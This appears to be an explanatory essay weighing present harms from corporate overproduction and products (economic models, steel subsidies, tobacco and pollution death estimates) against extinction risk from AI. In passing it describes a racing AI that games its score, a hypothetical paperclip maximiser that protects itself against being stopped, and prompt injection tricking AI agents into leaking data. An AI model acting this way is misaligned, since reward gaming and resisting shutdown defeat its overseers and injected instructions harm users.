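# Harm from Corporate Overproduction Today and the Risk of Extinction from AI: Which Should Come First

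## The two harms and how they came to be compared

Companies often make more than people will buy, or more than is good for the people around them, and some of their products do serious damage. Some writers compare that damage with the possible extinction of humanity by a future artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of the present-harms-first view think that harm done now by companies and economic systems deserves more attention than the risk of extinction from AI. Supporters of the extinction-first view think that reducing this risk deserves priority over most present harms, because the loss would be total and permanent. Even people who believe both harms are real may have to choose which to put first, because attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.

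Some who put AI first also argue that if people can make a very capable AI safe, they can then use it to solve their other problems, including pollution. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation critical of this reasoning, gives the example of fusion power, which AI would help make commercially viable and which would in turn solve environmental problems.

### Terms

Overproduction has two senses. The everyday sense is producing more than people buy, as when a clothing chain orders 10,000 winter coats, sells 7,000, and marks down, stores or burns the rest.

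Economists use "overproduction" to mean output beyond what firms would make if they paid the full cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a litre of petrol costs $1.00 to produce and sells for $1.00, but its exhaust does $0.50 of damage to other people's lungs and to the climate. A driver who values the litre at $1.20 buys it. Its full cost, including the damage, is $1.50, which is more than it is worth to the driver, so it would have been better not to produce it. Because all the petrol sells, the seller has no reason to think that anything is wrong.

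The fifty cents is an external cost, meaning harm from making or using a product that falls on people who neither sell nor buy it. By this definition, the asthma of a child who lives with a smoker is an external cost, but the smoker's own lung cancer is not. Critics of corporations usually have both kinds of harm in mind. Public-health researchers include both in a wider term, the commercial determinants of health, which covers the ways firms' products and practices affect people's health, for good or ill.

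Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die within a stated period. The period matters a good deal: a risk of 1 per cent per year, kept up for a century, comes to about 63 per cent, while a risk of 1 per cent per century is just that. Existential risk is broader. It is the probability of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. (Journalists and campaigners also use "existential" for any grave threat to anything, which causes some confusion in this dispute.)

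The worry here is about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. People usually worry that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals different from those its makers or the public want. A system can be misaligned without malice, or even much intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute, describes a program that developers trained to collect as many points as possible in a computer racing game. They expected it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points.

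An optimiser is anything that steers events towards one measure of success, such as profit or a training score. The racing program is an optimiser, and a company arguably is too if its managers answer for its share price and little else. Much of the comparison between firms and AI depends on the term applying to both.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Many people who think the risk of extinction should come first are longtermists, but they don't have to be, since extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

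### The paperclip thought experiment

Both sides use the same story, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper considers how a superintelligence might fail to care about humanity's welfare. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve a small group of people, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing its goals and produce a machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Such a machine would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would harm people without any ill will, because they were in the way or made of useful material.

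Paperclips are a deliberately dull choice. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a web forum about AI and reasoning, explains that hardly anyone would give an AI this goal, and that it stirs none of the feelings that curing cancer or winning a war would. The example is meant to show that a goal can look harmless and still be fatal when something powerful enough pursues it. Later retellings spell out a further step. In the version that Brookings takes from the economist Joshua Gans, people try to stop the machine, and it works out that being stopped would mean fewer paperclips. It therefore starts to protect itself, and it is much cleverer than the people trying to stop it.

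People disagree about what mistake the story illustrates. In Bostrom's telling, designers get the goal wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote in 2018 that in the original, more extreme idea, designers lose control of the goal altogether, and the machine ends up pursuing something that looks random to us, which happens to be tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. The difference matters for the comparison with firms. A company that chases profit at everyone else's expense looks quite like Bostrom's machine, which does what its makers set it to do, but much less like Yudkowsky's, because the company's goal is clear.

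### Three harms that get run together

The argument is often hard to follow because it involves three harms, and people slide between them.

Firms can cause harm without AI, as with cigarettes, exhaust fumes and the burnt coats. AI products already cause harm when a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group, a fraudster imitates a relative's voice, or someone loses a job to software. Extinction would come from future AI systems more powerful than those now in use.

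A government setting priorities should consider harm from AI products, such as the hiring program, separately from other harm by firms, even though firms sell these products too. Evidence about biased software doesn't help officials estimate how many people die from fuel smoke, and a tax that cuts smoking doesn't reduce voice fraud.

A remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng has been used to make two different arguments. Ng reportedly said in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings repeats the remark to argue that policymakers and AI researchers should spend most of their effort on AI's more urgent risks. (That advice also rested on a July 2025 judgement, which has not held up, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research.) Mike Loukides (2019) had earlier used the remark in *Maximizing paper clips*, an essay for the technology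 publisher O'Reilly, to argue that organisations already maximise paperclips of their own, that the planet is overheating, and that talk about future AI is a way of avoiding these problems.

So a remark about which AI problems deserve work has become a reason to deal with corporations. If Ng was right, extinction by future AI can wait, but that doesn't settle what should get the attention instead. Brookings has a fair reason for directing attention to present-day AI faults, because the same researchers have the skills and their work on misalignment in today's models may give clues to the later problem. That reason doesn't apply to petrol or cigarettes, so putting them first requires evidence about them.

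Loukides connects the present and future problems by suggesting that they "are really the same", and that people who learn to control today's firms will get the tools to control tomorrow's AI. He may be right, but that is a separate claim, and Ng's remark doesn't support it.

### From the early essays to the 2023 statement

Writers were comparing corporations to runaway AI well before chatbots were in circulation. By the late 2010s several, including the science-fiction authors Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, were describing companies as the paperclip maximisers of the present. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a 2017 essay from the digital-art organisation Rhizome, reads the paperclip thought experiment as a horror story about accumulation, and complains that Bostrom criticises the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it. The publisher Tim O'Reilly made a related point about finance in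 his book *What's the Future*. Loukides, who draws on O'Reilly and Stross, mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading software went wrong. He thinks the software is more dangerous when it works as intended, because then it maximises short-term returns to shareholders and ignores everything else.

These essays had a fairly small audience, but the dispute became public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their biggest experiments. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google and began to warn the public about the technology.

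On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed it by its release, Fortune (2023) reported. They included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three companies then building some of the most capable systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed.

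Bill McKibben, a veteran climate campaigner, is also on the list. He has spent much of his career on the damage that fossil fuels do to people who neither sold nor burned them, and he evidently did not think signing would betray that work.

The statement calls extinction risk *a* global priority alongside other catastrophes. It does not rank that risk above harm by firms, which it does not mention. The press release calls it crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people already feel. The extinction-first view is much stronger than this, so a signature on the statement does not prove that the signer holds it.

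On the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. That June, an editorial in *Nature* called for attention to AI's present risks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, had already objected to Hinton's warnings. She told Fast Company that it was disappointing to hear them from someone who "didn't really show up" when Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers formerly at Google, were taking real risks to oppose what technology companies were doing.

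### Whittaker's remarks of November 2025

The most quotable statement of the present-harms case is also attributed to Whittaker. According to Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), she told the Web Summit in Lisbon that "AI is already killing us today", and that people can see this without imagining a machine that wipes them out a decade from now. In his account, she was referring to lost jobs, concentrated power, disinformation and surveillance. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, gives the source as her closing keynote on 13 November 2025. He also quotes a keynote in Berlin the next day and lists a *Guardian* interview of 3 November.

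El Louadi's paper is the only known source for the Lisbon quotation, and no recording, transcript or news report of it has been found. Web Summit's *Opening remarks* (2025), a machine-written summary of how the last afternoon began, does not mention Whittaker, but this is weak evidence against the quotation because the summary is not a full list of speakers. Still, the quotation should count as unconfirmed until an original is found.

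Whittaker's confirmed remarks from that month were narrower. At the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, she spoke to the reporter Beatrice Nolan about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (*AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, 2025). Agents need access to data such as passwords, bank details and private messages, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that trick them into handing it over. The "existential threat" in the headline is to Signal and other app makers, and the article does not mention human extinction. Whittaker did blame economic pressure, saying that companies release products recklessly and bypass their own security teams because they have spent enormous sums on AI and must keep justifying their valuations to investors every quarter.

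She made a broader version of the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), she traces the present form of AI to the advertising-based platforms of the 1990s and 2000s, which left data and computing power "pooled in the hands of a handful of actors". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sat beside her. Two months earlier, in his own talk in Lisbon, summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), he had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Someone who fears extinction may well be angry about present harm too. At Davos, Tegmark complained both about companies that sell "AI girlfriends" to 12-year-olds and about companies that set out to build superintelligence, and said that American law regulates both less strictly than sandwich shops.

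All of these remarks, including the unconfirmed ones, concern AI and the companies that make it, and so does El Louadi's own argument. He sorts risks into an observable level, with job losses, bias and concentrated power, and a speculative level, with misaligned superintelligence and AI that improves itself. Every entry on both levels is an AI risk, so his table cannot show that harms from overproduction, such as unsold coats or exhaust fumes, matter more than extinction. Even the observable level includes losses that have not happened, because under "current impact" he lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk".

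The argument continued on much the same terms in the autumn of 2026. In September, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives grow very rich. On 1 October, Gebru said in an interview with Amy Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that existing laws could already hold AI companies liable and that the companies are attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

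## How firms come to produce too much

Firms usually produce too much because it is profitable, rather than by mistake. Someone else bears part of the harm or expense of the extra output, perhaps a neighbour with asthma or a government that helps fund a steel industry because it wants one. Some causes have little to do with the pursuit of profit, which matters when judging how far corporations are to blame for the damage.

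### Costs that the producer does not pay

The petrol example concerned a single litre. To work out how much a whole industry overproduces, economists also need to know how much people buy at each price. Suppose that P = 100 − q, where q is the number of units sold in a year and P is the price in dollars at which they all sell. At $99 buyers take one unit, and at $50 they take fifty. Each unit costs $20 to make and has an external cost of $30.

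Competing firms keep adding units as long as the price exceeds their cost of making one more, which economists call the marginal cost. At an output of q units, the price is 100 − q dollars and the firms' marginal cost is $20, so they stop at 80 units. But the full cost of a unit to everyone is $50, so the best output is 50 units, where 100 − q = 50. The 30 units beyond that are worth less to their buyers than their full cost. The difference grows from zero at the 50th unit to $30 at the 80th, averaging $15, so the total loss is 30 × $15 = $450.

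This loss is much smaller than the total damage to outsiders. At 80 units the industry does $2,400 of damage, but $1,500 of that would remain at the best output of 50 units, because those units are worth more to their buyers than their full cost, including the damage. An industry's total damage therefore doesn't measure how much people would gain if it produced less.

Prices normally lead people to economise. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of tin. If a source of supply disappears, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. Nobody has to pay for exhaust fumes, so no price leads people to produce less of them. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, traces the standard remedy to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments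 tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause.

In 1960 another economist, Ronald Coase, pointed out that the people involved can sometimes settle the matter themselves. In Helbling's illustration, a landlord pays a factory to pollute less and recovers the money through higher rents. This requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and both sides to have the same information. A landlord and a factory might reach such a deal, but the millions of people who breathe exhaust fumes can't. Helbling also considers private bargains over greenhouse gases unfeasible.

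Economists usually criticize monopolies for producing too little. A single seller of the product in the example would recognize that each extra unit lowers the price of all the others, and would earn the most by selling 40 units at $60.

| | Units | Gain to buyers and sellers | Harm to outsiders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 80 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $800 |
| Best output | 50 | $2,750 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
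| Monopoly | 40 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

So the monopolist makes too little, but comes much closer to the best result than the competing firms do. If the harm were more than $40 a unit, the best output would be under 40 units, and even the monopolist would make too much. Knowing that a corporation dominates its market is therefore not enough to tell whether it makes too much or too little.

Defenders of mass production reply that it has made food, clothes and fuel cheap, a benefit the example already includes. Buyers gain $3,200 when competing firms make 80 units, which exceeds the harm, so making 80 units is better than making none but still worse than making 50. The example leaves out who the buyers are. A poor family may need fuel badly but be unable to pay much for it, and if the price rises to $50, such families will be among the first to go without.

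### Ordering more than will sell

Every unit sells in the example, so it doesn't explain the burnt coats. The usual explanation for those is the newsvendor model from inventory theory, named after a street seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one.

Take a shop that sells a coat for $40. It pays $8 for each coat and can get rid of leftovers for $2, which is their salvage value. If it has too few coats, it misses $32 of profit on each lost sale. If it has too many, it loses only $6 on each leftover. The shop should therefore lean heavily towards having too many, and the model gives the exact amount. It should order enough to cover demand with a probability of

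(price − cost) ÷ (price − salvage value) = (40 − 8) ÷ (40 − 2) ≈ 84 per cent.

Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 coats and a standard deviation of 300. Demand stays below about 1,300 coats 84 per cent of the time, so the shop orders about 1,300. On average, it will have about 325 left over, a quarter of the order, and will turn away only about 25 customers. It expects to earn roughly $29,250, compared with $27,450 if it had ordered 1,000. Planned waste can therefore be profitable even for a manager who forecasts demand as well as anyone could.

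Low production costs make coats affordable for most people, but they also make it sensible for the shop to order more coats and throw more away. If each coat cost the shop $20 instead of $8, it would order about 1,020 and expect only 130 leftovers.

Firms also order more when someone else pays for disposal. Aiello, Muriana and colleagues (2025), in *A sustainable inventory management model for closed loop supply chain*, argue that ordinary use of the newsvendor rule is a main cause of overproduction because society pays to deal with the waste. If the shop had to spend $10 to dispose of each unsold coat, instead of receiving $2, it would order about 1,110 coats and expect about 180 leftovers. In their own worked example, which adds reuse and recycling and charges the supply chain for treating its waste, leftovers fall by 65 per cent, but lost sales rise by 83.4 per cent and profit falls by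 26.2 per cent. These results come from a model with chosen numbers, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The model suits newspapers better than most goods. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) points out that unsold stock in most businesses does not become useless overnight. A shop that can sell a plain black coat next winter has less to throw away. It is unclear whether human error adds to the waste. Aiello and colleagues think it does, because managers overestimate the cost of a lost sale. They add that many contracts penalise suppliers who fail to deliver in full. In experiments, however, people tend to order too close to average demand, which for a coat with this profit margin would mean ordering fewer than the rule recommends.

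### Wants that producers create

Both models take people's wants as given. John Kenneth Galbraith, the best-known critic of that assumption, thought that producers create many of the wants they then satisfy. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, he describes two ways this happens: people want what they see others enjoying ("One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish"), and companies advertise. He compares the defender of ever more production to someone who admires a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning. Formally, he concludes only that economists can no longer assume people in a rich society are better off when production is higher.

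Galbraith's complaint is about the value of the goods to the people who buy them. This differs from both usual senses of overproduction, since the goods sell and may harm nobody else. In the worked example, a buyer who pays $60 is counted as getting $60 of benefit. If an advertisement produced most of that willingness to pay, the $3,200 gain from trade is doubtful, and so is every calculation that uses it.

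Hayek replied in 1961, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, that almost all wants come from other people, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had written novels, but it would be absurd to conclude that novels don't matter. He also argued that no producer can determine what people want, because each competes with many others for the same customers. He conceded that if producers could, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

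Hayek is right that a want can matter whatever its origin, but his point about competition is weaker. Rival cigarette companies' advertising may cancel out in its effect on market share and still persuade more people to smoke. The test is therefore whether advertising raises total consumption of a product, and for some products it does. *An overview of the commercial determinants of health* (Mialon, 2020), a review of the public-health literature, reports ample evidence that marketing unhealthy products to children and adolescents makes them consume more. This supports Galbraith on sweets and cigarettes, but not on most of what a rich society produces. He never meant his argument to apply to food for hungry people, who want it without being persuaded by advertising.

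Short product lives can also raise output. A household that replaces its phone every two years buys twice as many phones as one that waits four. Aiello and colleagues mention that obsolescence in electronics also leaves companies with older models that nobody wants. But a phone can become obsolete because the new one is much better, so rapid replacement alone doesn't prove that the maker planned the obsolescence.

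### Subsidised steel and solar panels

Steelmakers can now produce far more than the world uses. The OECD, a forum of mostly rich countries, estimated excess capacity in 2025 at 640 million tonnes (*International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying*, 2026). That was about a quarter of world capacity, which was 2,445 million tonnes according to EUROMETAL's *Global steel excess capacity set to reach 745 million mt by 2028* (2026). The OECD expects steelmakers to add up to 139 million tonnes of capacity by 2028 while demand grows by 34 million, which would bring the excess to 745 million.

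A mill's excess capacity leads to overproduction only if the owner uses it, which can make sense even at a loss. Suppose a tonne costs $400 in ore, energy and wages, and the owner owes another $150 a tonne in debt and upkeep whether or not the mill runs. At a price of $450, the owner loses $100 a tonne by running the mill but would lose $150 by stopping. If the provincial government adds $60 for each tonne, it makes sense to keep running until the price falls below $340.

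In China, the OECD counted 59 new provincial and municipal programmes supporting steel in 2025, some of which tie the money to how much a firm produces or sells. Relative to its assets, the median Chinese steel firm received 15 times as much in subsidies as firms elsewhere in 2024, up from 10 times in 2023, according to the OECD's announcement, *Steel excess capacity continues to weigh on global markets* (2026). As building slowed at home, Chinese mills sold more abroad, and their exports reached a record 131 million tonnes in 2025, two and a half times the 2020 figure.

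State-owned firms also overproduce. The OECD lists preferential treatment of these firms among the measures that keep steel output in the Middle East and North Africa well above what the market would support. It also finds that the more subsidy firms receive, the less their market share depends on profitability or efficiency. This complicates the view that the pursuit of profit causes overproduction. A firm that seeks profit at least has a reason to stop at some point, as the competing firms in the worked example do at 80 units. A mill that depends on payments per tonne has less reason to stop, and in that respect it resembles the paperclip machine more than an ordinary company does.

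China rejects the charge of excess capacity. In *'Excess capacity' claims rejected* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily reported that the Ministry of Commerce had published a position paper in July 2026 arguing that supply and demand are never in lasting balance, and that a vice-minister had accused other economies of using the issue to justify protectionism. The OECD is not neutral either, since its members' steelmakers compete with Chinese ones, though it acknowledges that some countries welcomed the cheaper steel. China is right that a country that produces more than its own people buy does not necessarily have excess capacity, because every exporter does so. The steel figures are harder to dismiss because they compare world capacity with world demand.

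In September 2026, Beijing introduced standards on energy use and cost accounting to curb below-cost sales of solar equipment, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). Chronic oversupply had pushed the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, below its average production cost, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (2026). Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* (2026) reports that China is on course to make five to eight times as many panels as its projected domestic demand. Sorensen thinks the underlying problem is that Chinese households can afford to buy too little.

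Solar panels also show that the two senses of overproduction can conflict. A panel that replaces coal power spares other people the smoke, but nobody pays the maker for that benefit. Helbling explains that markets produce too little of goods that benefit outsiders. By the economists' definition, the world may be making too few solar panels even while manufacturers can't sell the ones they have.

### Investors who expect growth

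Shareholders also press companies to grow. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, explains this pressure in *Two weak spots in Big Tech economics* (2025), on his blog Pluralistic. When he wrote, investors were paying $37.65 for each dollar of Amazon's yearly profit but only $13.34 for each dollar of profit at Target, an American retail chain, because they expected Amazon to keep growing.

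A change in expected growth can produce a gap of that size. Suppose investors want a return of 8 per cent a year. A share that pays $1 every year for ever is worth 1 ÷ 0.08 = $12.50. If the payment grows by 5 per cent a year, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05) = $33.33. If investors then decide that the growth has ended, the price falls by more than 60 per cent, even though the company earns as much as it did the day before.

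A high share price is also useful in itself. Amazon can pay engineers and buy other companies with new shares, which cost it nothing to create, whereas Target has to pay more in cash. Doctorow describes how Facebook reported slower growth than it had forecast in 2022 and lost about a quarter of a trillion dollars in market value in a day. After such a fall, executives who hold shares lose much of their wealth, and key staff may leave. In Salon's 2026 interview *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Doctorow criticises people on the left who treat endless growth as an ideology, because they overlook these rational motives.

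His argument explains why technology companies need a story about growth. He counts the metaverse, cryptocurrency and AI among those stories, though a story told to hold up a share price may still come true. The argument also fits Whittaker's complaint that quarterly pressure leads companies to release AI agents recklessly. It explains much less about coats and steel, because firms can increase profit by raising prices or cutting costs without making more goods, and investors expect little growth from the chain that sells physical goods. Evidence from clothing companies would be needed to blame shareholders for unsold clothes.

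### Keeping the cost unpaid

If an external cost leads to overproduction, a government could make the producer pay it, and companies work hard to prevent this. In the worked example, the monopolist earns $1,600 a year. With a tax of $30 a unit, it would sell 25 units at $75 and earn $625, so stopping the tax is worth $975 a year to it. The monopolist would have some grounds for objecting, since the tax would also push output well below the best level of 50. The competing firms in the example earn nothing above their costs, so they have much less reason to fight the tax. A dominant company may therefore restrict its own output while doing more than anyone else to keep producers from having to pay for the harm.

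According to Mialon, companies lobby officials, give money to political parties, pay for favourable research, try to discredit unfavourable research, go to court, and offer voluntary schemes in place of rules. The evidence is best for tobacco, because lawsuits in the 1990s gave researchers access to the companies' internal documents, which revealed many attempts to weaken and delay controls on smoking. Mialon also cites research on a British scheme, the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which alcohol companies helped shape the kind of regulation they preferred and avoided stricter measures. This resembles the regulatory capture of which Gebru accuses AI companies.

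None of this shows how much more people smoke or drink because of lobbying. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare places that passed similar rules early with places that passed them late, and show that lobbying caused the delay.

### Too much, or the wrong kind

An industry that does a lot of harm may be making too much, or it may be making its product badly. Suppose someone invents a filter that costs $5 a unit and removes all $30 of harm that each unit does in the worked example. The full cost of a unit falls from $50 to $25, and the best output rises from 50 units to 75. Competing firms were making 80, so nearly all of the apparent overproduction came from the lack of a filter. The net gain more than doubles, from $1,250 at the old best output to about $2,800 at the new one.

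To tell whether harm comes from the quantity of a product or from its design, researchers need to know what a cleaner version would cost and whether harm falls when the design changes but sales stay the same. Petrol cars can be compared with electric ones in this way. No filter has made cigarettes safe, so the quantity sold matters much more for them.

Unsold goods require other evidence. Stock that piles up year after year suggests too much output, while one bad season may only mean that fashion changed. A price below average cost, as with polysilicon, suggests the same but doesn't prove it, because a firm with large fixed costs will accept such a price in any slump. If producers keep selling below their running costs, someone is probably subsidising them, and the clearest test is whether they shut down when the subsidy ends.

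Excess steel output helps keep steelmaking polluting. According to the OECD, about 86 per cent of Chinese companies' steel investments abroad go into large plants based on blast furnaces, which emit more than electric arc furnaces. Low prices leave other steelmakers with little money for cleaner plants, and several have postponed low-emission projects.

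## What overproduction and harmful products cost today

Nobody has estimated the total cost of overproduction. Researchers have counted the deaths from certain products, estimated the amount of unworn clothing that firms destroy, and compared the coal, oil and gas that governments plan to extract with what climate targets allow. The death counts are the most alarming, and they mostly concern goods that people buy and use.

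### Deaths from tobacco, alcohol, food and fuel

In 2024 the World Health Organization warned that the tobacco, alcohol, fossil fuel and ultra-processed food industries cause 19 million deaths a year, according to Leão's *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* (2025). Ultra-processed food is factory-made food with ingredients that few people keep in a kitchen, such as high-fructose corn syrup.

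Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had published the same total a year earlier in *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*. They took it from the 2019 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, which is run from the University of Washington and estimates deaths by cause in 204 countries and territories. The total was 34 per cent of the world's 56 million deaths in 2019. They also gave a higher total of 33 million, using other studies of diet, air pollution and alcohol.

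*Commercial Determinants of Noncommunicable Diseases in the WHO European Region* (Eckhardt, 2024) puts the toll in that region, which stretches into Central Asia, at 2.7 million deaths in 2021, or 24.5 per cent of all deaths. About 175,000 of these deaths were from hazards at work, such as carcinogens and injuries. The most recent world figures are in *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio and colleagues, 2026), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It adds pesticides and other manufactured chemicals to the list and attributes 31 per cent of deaths worldwide to the five products.

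Estimated deaths a year, in millions:

| | European Region, 2021 | World, 2026 article | World, higher estimates from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1.15 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Alcohol | 0.43 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Food | 0.39 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Fossil fuels | 0.58 | 8.1 | over 10 |
| Chemicals | not counted | 1.8 | not counted |
| Hazards at work | 0.17 | not counted | not counted |
| Sum | 2.72 | 21.2 | 33 |

The percentages are not fully comparable because they are based on different totals for annual deaths. The Center to End Corporate Harm (2025), the group behind the 2026 article, calculates its 31 per cent from 68 million deaths a year, a total increased by the Covid-19 pandemic. The same 21.2 million deaths would have been 38 per cent of all deaths in 2019. Jankhotkaew, Kosinska and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial determinants of health; accentuating positive, curtailing negative impacts*, still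 quote the 2019 share of about a third.

### How researchers link a death to a product

A death certificate may record a heart attack, but it rarely records whether smoking brought it on. Researchers therefore estimate the attributable fraction, which is the share of deaths from a disease that would not have happened if nobody had been exposed to the risk. Let p be the share of people exposed, and let RR, the relative risk, be how many times likelier they are than others to die of the disease. The attributable fraction is then

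p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1)).

Suppose that a fifth of the population smokes and that smoking triples the risk of dying from a disease, so that p = 0.2 and RR = 3. The fraction of deaths attributable to smoking is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29 per cent. In a town of 10,000 people where 1 per cent of non-smokers die of the disease, 80 of the 8,000 non-smokers and 60 of the 2,000 smokers die, a total of 140. If nobody smoked, 100 would die, so smoking accounts for 40 of the 140 deaths, or 29 per cent.

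The 2019 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, described in *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* (Murray, Aravkin and colleagues, 2020), did calculations of this kind for dangers from tobacco to dirty air. The answer depends heavily on the relative risk. If smokers in the town also drink more or do more dangerous work, part of their extra risk isn't caused by smoking. If smoking only doubles the risk, the fraction drops from 29 to 17 per cent.

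*We figured out the deadliest company in the world* (2026), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom The Examination, reports that some researchers think the study exaggerates smoking deaths in China because it doesn't allow enough for the coal dust and polluted air that Chinese smokers also breathe. Eckhardt told the reporters that the study is still "the most accurate data we have". No other study is as broad.

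The tobacco figures are the firmest. The Examination found that even the lowest plausible estimate for tobacco since 1990 exceeds the highest for any other industry. Alcohol is less certain. Eckhardt mentions that the WHO's own estimate for Europe is 8.8 per cent of deaths, more than double the 3.8 per cent in the table. Worldwide, the WHO counts 2.6 million alcohol deaths against the 1.8 million in the 2026 article, as Movendi International's *New NEJM study reveals Big Alcohol is a corporate vector* (2026) points out. (Movendi campaigns against alcohol and prefers the higher number.)

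The estimates for food are much less reliable because the Global Burden of Disease study has no category for ultra-processed food. Researchers instead add up deaths from four features of diet: too much salt, processed meat, sugary drinks and trans fats. Salt accounts for nearly two thirds of the food deaths in the European figures, which count salt added in home cooking as well as salt in factory-made food. The 11 million in the last column is an even looser estimate because it covers unhealthy diets as a whole, including diets with too little fruit or wholegrain, which are hard to blame on any company.

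The widest disagreement is over fossil fuels. The 8.1 million deaths in the 2026 article match the Global Burden of Disease total for all air pollution in 2021, which includes smoke from cooking over wood and dung. The Examination relied on a 2021 study that attributed only about 27 per cent of deaths from fine particles to fossil fuels, and the rest to sources such as desert dust, forest fires and building sites. Even using the highest plausible number of particle deaths and attributing every ozone death to fossil fuels, it estimated 58.5 million deaths between 1990 and 2023, or about 1.7 million a year. Air pollution from fossil fuels may therefore kill fewer than two million people a year or more than ten million, depending on which method is right. None of these figures includes deaths from a warmer climate.

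### Plastics

Plastic output rose from 2 million tonnes in 1950 to 475 million in 2022, and without new policies it may reach 1,200 million by 2060. These figures come from *The Lancet Countdown on health and plastics* (Landrigan, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025), which announced a project to track the harm plastics do. Besides demand, the growth comes from oil companies and oil-producing states, which are putting more of their output into plastics as the outlook for fossil energy weakens. Saudi Aramco plans to use about a third of its oil for plastics and other petrochemicals by 2030. Governments also sell plastic makers cheap energy and raw materials, a subsidy worth about $43 billion in 2024.

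Landrigan and colleagues put the health-related losses from plastics at more than $1.5 trillion a year. That estimate is less certain than it sounds, and it covers only three chemicals, in 38 countries with a third of the world's people, in 2015. The chemicals are bisphenol A (BPA), a building block of hard plastics; DEHP, which makes plastic flexible; and PBDEs, a family of flame retardants. The underlying study linked BPA to 237,000 deaths from heart disease and 194,000 from stroke, and DEHP to 164,000 deaths among people aged 55 to 64. Children born that year lost a total of 11.7 million IQ points because of their mothers' exposure to PBDEs.

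These estimates assume that the chemicals cause the diseases associated with them. People with more BPA in their blood may also eat more packaged food, and a study that doesn't fully separate the two will count harm from the diet as harm from the chemical. Estimates for the United States vary greatly with the method used. The $1.5 trillion figure came from researchers who had earlier put the American cost of the same three chemicals at $675 billion a year. Another team, looking at the same classes of chemical, put the cost at 1.22 per cent of national income in 2018, or about $250 billion.

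The true cost could also be higher, because plastics can contain more than 16,000 chemicals, and over two thirds of these have no public hazard information. But the $1.5 trillion is only partly a cost of making too much plastic. It is largely a cost of making the wrong kind, since a manufacturer can leave out a flame retardant without making less plastic. Leaving it out helps only if the replacement is safer, and sometimes it isn't.

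Packaging and other throwaway items are a better example of harm from sheer quantity. Single-use plastics make up 35 to 40 per cent of plastic output, and less than a tenth of all plastic is recycled. Making plastic also pollutes the air, whatever additives it contains. Landrigan and colleagues report an estimate that fine particles from plastic production killed 158,000 people in 2015.

### Clothes that nobody wears

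Clothing offers the clearest evidence of overproduction in the everyday sense. The European Environment Agency estimates that on average 21 per cent of textile products in Europe go unsold. That is close to the share in the newsvendor example, where the coat shop expected to have a quarter of its order left over. Firms later sell most of this unsold stock at a discount or abroad, and they destroy about a fifth of it.

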